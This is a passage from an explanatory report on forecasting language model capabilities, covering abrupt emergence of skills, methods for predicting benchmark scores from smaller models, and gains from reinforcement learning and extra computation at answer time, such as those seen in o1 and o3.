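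More direct evidence comes from Pythia, a family of public language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size with different random starting points. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability that a model assigned to the right number stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Since probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump.

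The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, which selects the earlier tokens a transformer uses for its next prediction. To continue a repetition, the model must both keep track of which token came before each one and copy the token that followed last time. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 components from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. The earlier model then recovered most of the missing performance, so it had lacked little else. Learning a rare skill of this kind can enable abilities that the rest of the model already supports.

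Such jumps can occur while the loss curve stays smooth because each has very little effect on the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and raises the probability of the right token from under 1% to about 61%, which cuts the loss on that token from 5 to 0.5. The average loss then falls by 0.000045, about a ninetieth of the error in Marin's unusually accurate loss forecast. A model that learns thousands of these skills at different times will have a smooth loss curve, even if it learns each one abruptly. Other researchers had proposed this explanation earlier. Baherwani and colleagues think their results support it, but they tested only small models and elementary skills.

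Testing a model during training gives limited protection against such surprises. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, warns that a little more training after the last test could produce a new capability. Researchers can also look for changes inside the model, but these don't always coincide with changes in its behaviour.

### Long tasks and differences between runs

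Errors compound over the steps of a long task just as they do over the tokens of a long answer. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a success rate of 98% per step gives 13% for the whole task, while 99.5% gives 61%. This calculation underestimates a model that can notice and correct its mistakes, but learning to do so could also cause a sudden improvement on long tasks.

Transformers need a minimum number of layers to carry out some chains of steps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. This limit comes from the model's structure, so a more lenient scoring rule wouldn't remove it. It probably matters less for reasoning models, which don't have to complete every step in one pass through the layers.

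Luck in training can also make an ability appear suddenly. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, with 200 runs at each model size that differed only in their random seeds. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

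A developer who trains only one model at each size can mistake this gradual change for a threshold. Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. The first success comes at the second size 27% of the time, at the third 32% and at the fourth 22%. If each size takes ten times the compute of the one before, luck alone can easily move the apparent threshold by a factor of 100 in compute.

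Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train large language models from scratch many times, so they took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its final layers in 80 different ways, and trained each version further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, one group of models scored near zero because they hadn't learned to give a valid answer, while the rest scored 25% (the score expected from guessing) or more. With a larger Qwen2.5 model, almost every version scored about 25% or better. The smaller models also split into two groups by their loss on the MMLU questions, but their ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so it didn't show which runs had succeeded.

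The experiment is artificial, and nobody knows how often full-size training runs split this way. When they do, a forecaster working before training can give only a probability that the ability will appear.

### Abruptness and predictability

The word "emergence" covers two separate questions, whether an ability rises abruptly and whether anyone could have predicted it. Wei and colleagues inferred that extrapolation could not predict an ability that small models lacked, and Schaeffer and colleagues treated sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of an emergent ability. The Word in Context task had both properties, while other tasks have only one. Its score stayed flat until models were very large, and GPT-3's creators looked for a solution other than scaling.

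HellaSwag scores rise smoothly as average loss falls, but the usual formula for turning loss into scores can still predict them poorly. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the formula was off by 4.0 percentage points on average, even given the true loss, compared with 6.6 points for guessing the same typical score every time. Their neural network, which also used early scores from each run, was off by just 0.5 points.

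On GSM8K, the scores of Marin's Delphi models are indistinguishable from noise until about $10^{22}$ training operations, and then the model trained with $10^{23}$ gets 25.9% of the problems right. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) predicted that score to within 3 percentage points with a method fitted only to models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations, by measuring how well they did when given hints. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, because their scores without hints were all close to zero and showed no trend to extend. The paper made its prediction after Marin had trained the large model, so it is a weaker test than a forecast published in advance.

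## Predicting benchmark scores before a model is trained

Developers usually forecast a benchmark score in two steps. They predict the planned model's loss from its size and training data, then convert that loss into a score with a curve fitted to smaller models. The forecast can come within a few percentage points of the actual score on benchmarks where the smaller models already do better than chance. The method fails on many other benchmarks, and most of the recent research tries to explain or avoid those failures.

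### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the method on two open OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They first trained a ladder of 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

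Instead of loss on general text, they used task loss, which is a model's loss on the correct answer to each benchmark question, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to the task losses of the ladder models, which gave a predicted task loss for any model size and amount of data. To turn a task loss $L$ into a score, they used an S-shaped curve:

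$$\text{score} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

A model with a very high loss scores $b$, roughly the score from guessing. As the loss falls, the score rises by up to $a$. The rise is steepest at $L_0$, and $k$ sets how steep it is. Bhagia and colleagues fitted this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder's training runs, because partly trained and finished models fall on nearly the same curve.

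Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. They were within 2 points on four benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They were least accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the predicted scores were about 17% too low in relative terms. When the team predicted scores directly from model size and data, without using the loss, the average error exceeded 30 points.

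These results come from benchmarks that suit the method. Bhagia and colleagues left out two others because their scores were too noisy. They also scored the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, instead of having it choose A, B, C or D. Models can't handle the lettered format until they have several billion parameters, so the ladder would have shown no trend. The noise can be measured before the target model is trained, and benchmarks on which the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated most near the end of training tended to have the largest forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82.

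Because the curve is S-shaped, the size of the error in the predicted score depends on where the new model falls on the curve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that guessing earns 25%, a perfect model earns 100%, $L_0$ is 1.00, $k$ is 15, and the forecast of task loss may be off by 0.04 in either direction.

| Predicted loss | Predicted score | Score if the true loss is 0.04 higher | Score if it is 0.04 lower |
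|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 25.8% | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| 1.00 | 62.5% | 51.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 99.5% |

An error of 0.04 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about 1 point at either end of the curve and by 22 points in the middle. On a loss of 1.00, that is a 4% error, about the best that researchers typically achieve with scaling laws. With the 0.2% error of Marin's best forecast, the score in the middle would be off by only half a point. Forecasters need that precision to predict a jump, because a score that is about to jump is entering the steep middle of the curve.

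### GPT-4's coding scores

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding ability without going through loss. It used HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and measured the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an approximate power law for a group of problems $P$:

$$-\mathrm{E}_P[\ln(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, and $\mathrm{E}_P$ is the average over the problems in the group. The logarithm distinguishes a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts from one that solves it once in 10,000, although both would usually fail an ordinary test. Suppose the left-hand side is 4 for a model with a millionth of the planned compute and 2 for a model with a thousandth. Each thousandfold increase in compute halves it, so the forecast for the full-size model is 1. These values correspond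 to typical (geometric average) pass rates of 2%, 14% and 37%.

OpenAI fitted the law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to plot, and almost as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI did not report the size of the prediction error for any group.

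OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is still one of the longest successful extrapolations of a benchmark score, but it covers only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. OpenAI was therefore predicting how reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally.

The same report includes a task on which extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would score lowest. In this task, called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models became less accurate on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

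### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice scores have a source of error that task loss doesn't capture. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracks individual questions from twelve benchmarks through each stage of scoring, using five families of open models. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer rose steadily with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions.

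However, an evaluator scores a question by comparing the correct answer with the other options. When Schaeffer and colleagues divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options, only about 40% of questions still had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Suppose a model gives the correct option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 40% and each of three wrong options 20%, so it gets the question right. Its successor gives the correct option 45% but one wrong option 50%, so it gets the question wrong, even though it has improved on the measure that scaling laws predict.

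Such reversals may not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to beating the correct answer. Using the Brier score, the smoother measure from the debate over sudden abilities, didn't restore the lost predictability either. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. That looks difficult because, although probabilities on right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, models that give the same probability to the right option can differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they give the wrong ones.

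Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler correction, a version of task loss that takes the wrong answer choices into account. It improved the forecasts for an easier set of science questions, but on MMLU the relative error rose from about 1% to almost 20%.

### How many benchmarks are predictable

An average over many benchmarks is easier to forecast than its parts. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For two of the larger models, they predicted the average error over a set of tasks from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute.

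In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that study one at a time. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to judge. The two studies are compatible because irregularities in individual tasks can partly offset one another in an average. But a forecast of the average does not identify which abilities will depart from it.

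The 39% figure probably understates how many tasks the best current methods can predict. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of loss. A task whose scores follow a clean S-shaped curve could fail that test, even though Bhagia's method is designed for such curves. Some of the irregularity also came from how the experiments were set up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues but improved smoothly in a second study, which gave the models more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

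The relationship between loss and benchmark score also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models seemed to score better at a given loss. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Forecasters therefore can't safely apply a loss-to-score curve from one developer's models to another's.

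### Fitting many developers' models at once

Outsiders usually can't train a ladder of smaller models that matches a commercial model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead used existing models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying factors that would account for the differences.

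Three factors explained about 97% of the variation. The largest, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained almost 80% on its own. Another reflected mathematics and coding, and the smallest mainly programming. For a model $m$ from family $f$, trained with compute $C_m$, the method assumes

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \ln C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score}_m \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha)$$

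where $S_m$ is the model's set of three factor values and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ belong to the task being forecast and are the same for every family, so models from all 21 families can help to fit them.

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and tested it on the 30 with more. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, among them unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The curves predicted where the stronger models would improve, even though many of the weaker ones had scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. (For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues had to lower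 the cutoff to a quarter of the compute, because too many of the supposedly weak models were already nearly perfect.)

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its fitted curves in May 2024. When checked that September, the curves had accurately predicted the performance of 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate test, the paper predicted GPT-4's overall scores on two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, from models that scored at least 10 points lower. Coding ability had a large weight in both predictions.

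Most of these were forecasts of one score from other scores. Ruan and colleagues needed GPT-4's results on ordinary benchmarks to place it on the curve, and those results weren't available until the model existed. The method is useful for estimating the result of an expensive test from cheaper ones. Forecasting an untrained model's scores requires first predicting its factor values from compute, and that relationship holds only within a family of models that keeps the same recipe. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a larger and newer set of models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* and also found that three factors explained most of the variation (about 95%). Only the largest factor rose clearly with compute, so compute predicts a model's general level better than its particular strengths.

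Zhang and colleagues mainly asked what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. Using about 7,000 models, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. At $10^{24}$ operations, for example, the curve reaches 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Researchers fitted curves relating benchmark scores to compute using models from one period, then tested them on models from the next three months. If a curve is right, 98% of the new models should score below it. On four of six benchmarks, the share that did was within 2 percentage points of that target. That margin is loose, because the share of models above the curve could double from 2% to 4% and still fall within it. Across all six benchmarks, the curves missed the target by an average of 2.2 percentage points,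 compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

These tests used only levels of compute that the earlier models had covered, so they show that the relationship lasted for a few months, but not what a larger training run would achieve. The relationship didn't last on the MATH problems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score attainable by a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% in 2022 to 94% in 2026, and a forecast based only on model size would have missed nearly all of that improvement. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the attainable score rose from 15% to 52% over the same period.

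### Abilities that small models don't yet show

When every small model scores near zero, there is no trend to fit. Researchers can get around this by fine-tuning the models, which means training them a little further on examples of the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, the ability appears in still weaker models. Because this shift follows a regular pattern, researchers can extrapolate backward from it to estimate when the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

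They fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data $D$ and fitted the loss $E$ at which the ability appears as

$$E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + c$$

They then reduced $D$ to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting $E$ is the pretraining loss at which a model should start to do the task from the prompt alone.

Snell and colleagues checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from the same series, OpenLLaMA. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. To see how far ahead the method worked, they repeated the fits without the best checkpoints. On MMLU, they could predict the ability with 4.3 times less compute than it needed to appear. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K and only about two on two other benchmarks.

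The standard for success, a prediction within 0.1 of the correct loss, was generous. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a difference of 0.1 in loss at around $10^{22}$ operations corresponds to about a fivefold difference in compute. A prediction could therefore pass even if its error was larger than the gap in compute it was meant to predict across. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1, but on GSM8K one prediction failed between two that succeeded. The method is promising for warning that an ability is close, but much less so for predicting which training run will produce it.

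Snell and colleagues estimated that models would begin to solve problems from APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. All three sizes of LLaMA 2 scored below 0.2% on the set. Checking the forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data as LLaMA 2. They warn that their fine-tuning method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

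Researchers can also get a signal from weak models by giving them hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues, whose forecast for Marin's largest Delphi model came within 3 points on GSM8K, made the questions gradually easier. They showed the model the first part of a correct solution, showed it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. With half the words of the solution visible, Delphi models trained with $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations scored above 7%. That is about a thousandth of the compute they need to score above noise without hints.

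More help and more compute had similar effects, so a single S-shaped curve could describe both:

$$\text{score} = \ell + (A - \ell)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

$H$ is the amount of help, and $\ell$ and $A$ are the lowest and highest scores on the curve. The full version also has a floor for models that still score at chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit the curve to small models at every level of help, then set $H$ to zero and $C$ to the compute of the larger model.

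They also tried the method on finished models from the Qwen and Gemma series, using parameter count in place of compute and harder tests such as competition mathematics. The median error over all their forecasts was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a curve fitted to scores without hints. The curve without hints sometimes failed badly. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score near 100% in competition mathematics for the largest, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

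Much of the precision on Delphi came from training several copies of each small model with different random seeds. With the project's original runs, most of which had only one seed per size, the average error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. The main comparisons also exclude cases in which every model in a series, including the largest, scored zero, which would be a useful test for false alarms. Hints require correct worked solutions, which will be harder to find for problems nobody has solved.

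### Forecasts during a training run

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also used worked solutions. They gave the model an expert's solution instead of asking it to solve the problem, and recorded how well it predicted each token, for example how often the expert's next token was among the model's five most probable choices. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics.

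Patel and colleagues used scores from early in one training run, that of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B, to predict the model's scores at the end, after about 18 times as much training. Their proxy's forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 points over ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute. But the proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten, and on one of the others it was off by 6.9 points while the prediction from compute was almost exact. They didn't test whether the same curves extend from small models to larger ones.

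One study used small models to predict which of 25 training datasets would produce the best model with a billion parameters. Results from models with as few as 4 million parameters identified the better dataset in over 85% of the possible pairs, using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute. This method predicts how the larger models will rank but not their scores, which is enough for a developer choosing between datasets.

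The neural network that Hu and colleagues trained to forecast scores also needs data from the first part of a training run. Their comparisons suggest that average loss is a poor intermediate step for predicting scores from compute. On eight of ten benchmarks, a version of the network given only early scores predicted better than one also given the average loss. The version given the probability of every token did best on nine of the ten. Average loss doesn't show which tokens a model predicts poorly, and these can differ between two models with the same average.

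In their 2026 experiments on very small models, Lourie and colleagues predicted the loss of a held-out larger model, but not its abilities. To draw conclusions about abilities, they assume that models trained on the same text with the same loss have the same abilities. A developer can therefore use such experiments to compare model designs, but not datasets.

### How far ahead the forecasts reach

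The distance from the largest model in the fit to the target varies enormously between these studies.

| Forecast | Target | Compute relative to the largest model in the fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, coding problems | Larger model | At least 1,000× | Small, but without a published figure |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K | Larger model | 1,000× | Under 3 points |
| Bhagia and colleagues, eight benchmarks | Two larger models | About 80× and 200× | About 4 points on average |
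| Snell and colleagues, first appearance of an ability | Larger models | 1.9× to 4.3× | Under 0.1 in loss |
| Patel and colleagues, ten benchmarks | Same model, later in training | About 18× | 2.4 points on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, highest attainable scores | Later models | Within the range already covered | 2.2 points in the share of models below the curve |

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a 1,000-fold increase in compute takes a little over four years, and a 4.3-fold increase takes about eleven months. For the abilities for which fine-tuning gave the least advance warning, the lead is about five months. Even five months would be useful to a developer, since it spans two or three of the recent intervals between leading models. But converting compute to time this way assumes that only compute changes. All the table's forecasts of larger models used small models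 trained with the same or a very similar recipe, and outsiders seldom have such small models for a commercial model.

Most of the targets were also base models answering short questions, which matters more for some benchmarks than for others. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already score close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, so a good forecast of the base model's score is nearly a forecast of the finished model's. On competition mathematics and instruction following, base models score far below the best post-trained models with the same pretraining compute.

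## Gains from reinforcement learning and from computation at answer time

Pretraining loss reflects almost none of the gains OpenAI's models made between 2023 and 2025. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, had 0.904. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger.

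### Equal loss, unequal ability

The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 combines figures from two companies. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, and Kaplan set them beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
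| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company.

GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than GPT-4o but no reasoning training, and it scored 10 points higher with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o would require a loss about 0.06 lower, thirty times the actual difference. The losses are somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI measured them on a small amount of held-out code, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of its curve is a measurement artefact. But an artefact would have to be very large to explain the gap. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but no upper limit.

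The Claude models fit the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude with a reasoning mode, scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor, which had scored 2.9 points higher than the model before it.

OpenAI doesn't disclose how its models descend from one another. AI Futures Project guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that around 2023 or 2024 the company began training its base models to reason, using RL on automatically graded problems and further training on high-quality data. The result, o1, scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, the company used ten times more training compute for RL and ten times more reasoning at answer time for o3. The score rose by another 6.5 points, but OpenAI didn't separate the effects of the two changes.

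### Learning from marked attempts

RL is simplest on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code with tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. At each training step, the model writes 16 solutions to each of 48 problems, and a program marks every solution. The training code then compares each mark with the average for that problem. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The code adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

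If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every one counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

If a model makes 16 independent attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning (RL), the chance that at least one succeeds is 81% if it solves the problem one time in ten, 15% if one time in a hundred, and under 2% if one time in a thousand. RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce, so the base model must already succeed occasionally. A small improvement in pretraining could bring many hard problems within reach of RL at once, so the finished model's capabilities might jump even though its pretraining loss fell very little.

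Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new ways to reason or just makes it use its best existing ones more often. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics tests, the trained model solved more problems than the base model when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had 1,024. RL had made it more reliable on some problems and worse on others. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, success on one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

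The trained model also used fewer strategies per question, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2. Yet about one in eight of its solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. Those strategies may be new, or the base model may use them too rarely for them to appear in 16 samples. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, shifting weight among existing strategies is enough to produce both the gains and the losses.

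If RL mostly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, forecasters can estimate the gains by giving the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem. The problems it solves even once are the most likely to become routine after RL. The developer could run this test before paying for the RL.

### Gains from more RL compute

Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute $C$ grows:

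$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the share solved at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B$ is 2, a model makes 20% of its gain by half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% by twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% by four times $C_{\text{mid}}$. After that, more compute adds little unless the developer changes the model or the method.

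The experiments took more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. DeepSeek used 100,000 hours on older chips for the RL of R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. In the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the run followed the prediction closely. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours of a run with a larger mixture-of-experts model, and it remained accurate up to 45,000 hours. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling.

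These forecasts are good, but they reach only two or three times beyond the data, whereas Marin's forecast of pretraining loss covered a factor of 300. They also start partway through a run, so they can't predict how a new base model will respond to RL. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose, but Khatri and colleagues leave open how well the gains generalise.

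Small technical choices changed the ceiling substantially. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches of problems. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones. An outsider who knew exactly how much compute a developer had used for RL would therefore still know little about the resulting gain.

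A performance ceiling is also hard to predict from early results. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of their runs, the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted almost perfectly. When the researchers continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while another trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both curves gave reliable forecasts for mathematics but less reliable ones for coding and planning.

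### More computation per answer

A developer can also improve results after training by using more computation for each answer, either on longer reasoning or on more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. A 5% chance becomes 40% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

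This formula is too optimistic for a whole benchmark, because some problems are harder than others. Cheng's base model solved BoxNet puzzles 3.8% of the time on average. If it had that chance on every puzzle, it would solve nearly all of them in 1,024 attempts. It solved only 34%, so its chance on most of the rest must have been close to zero. Someone also has to pick out the right attempt, which is easy only if there is a way to check it.

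When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute and with the logarithm of inference compute. The compute axes had no numbers, so outsiders couldn't work out how much compute each additional point of accuracy required. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% with one attempt, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000 attempts.

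Three months later, OpenAI announced o3 with a score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. GPT-4o had scored 5%. A preview version of o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much compute. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, later put the cost of the higher score at about $4,500 per puzzle, though its estimates have varied. OpenAI had also trained the preview on some of the benchmark's public examples. The version of o3 released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting.

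The first version of ARC-AGI is no longer difficult for frontier models. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at under $12 per puzzle, almost 400 times cheaper than the o3 preview. Developers now compete on the third version.

Models may also differ in how much they gain from extra reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this could explain why capability indices stayed on trend in 2026 even though the loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster. METR says it reviewed its note on the hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research. We can't use loss to determine whether the hypothesis is right because, according to OpenAI as quoted by overfeed.news, reasoning before an answer doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

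### What forecasters could have known before o1

The techniques behind reasoning models were public well before September 2024. Cheng and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023 showing that it helps to have models write out their reasoning and to sample several solutions. In May 2023, OpenAI published a method for training a model to grade each step of a mathematical solution. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems, and in July 2024 it reported on an OpenAI reasoning project code-named Strawberry. A careful reader could have expected OpenAI to release a model that reasoned at length, probably within a year or two.

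The size of the gain was much harder to foresee. The best public evidence was probably DeepSeek's February 2024 paper, which introduced the RL method that Khatri and colleagues later used as their starting point. RL raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that RL adds about five points.

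Compute trends did not help forecasters anticipate that progress was about to speed up. Developers hadn't published enough figures on RL compute to extrapolate a trend, and OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI wrote in early 2025 that every frontier model since GPT-4, except the new Grok 3, had used about as much training compute as GPT-4 or less. Anyone forecasting from these inputs would have predicted modest progress.

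Once o1 was out, the next step was easier to predict because OpenAI's charts showed no levelling off, but o3's results still surprised close followers of the field. A reaction in *o3 oh my* calls its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, a milestone the writer had expected later than December 2024. By early 2025, Epoch AI expected the coming generation to use perhaps a hundred times more compute for reasoning RL, and predicted large gains in mathematics and programming. Epoch could base this forecast on compute only because o1 had already shown what compute spent on reasoning RL could do.

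### Whether RL gave a one-time gain

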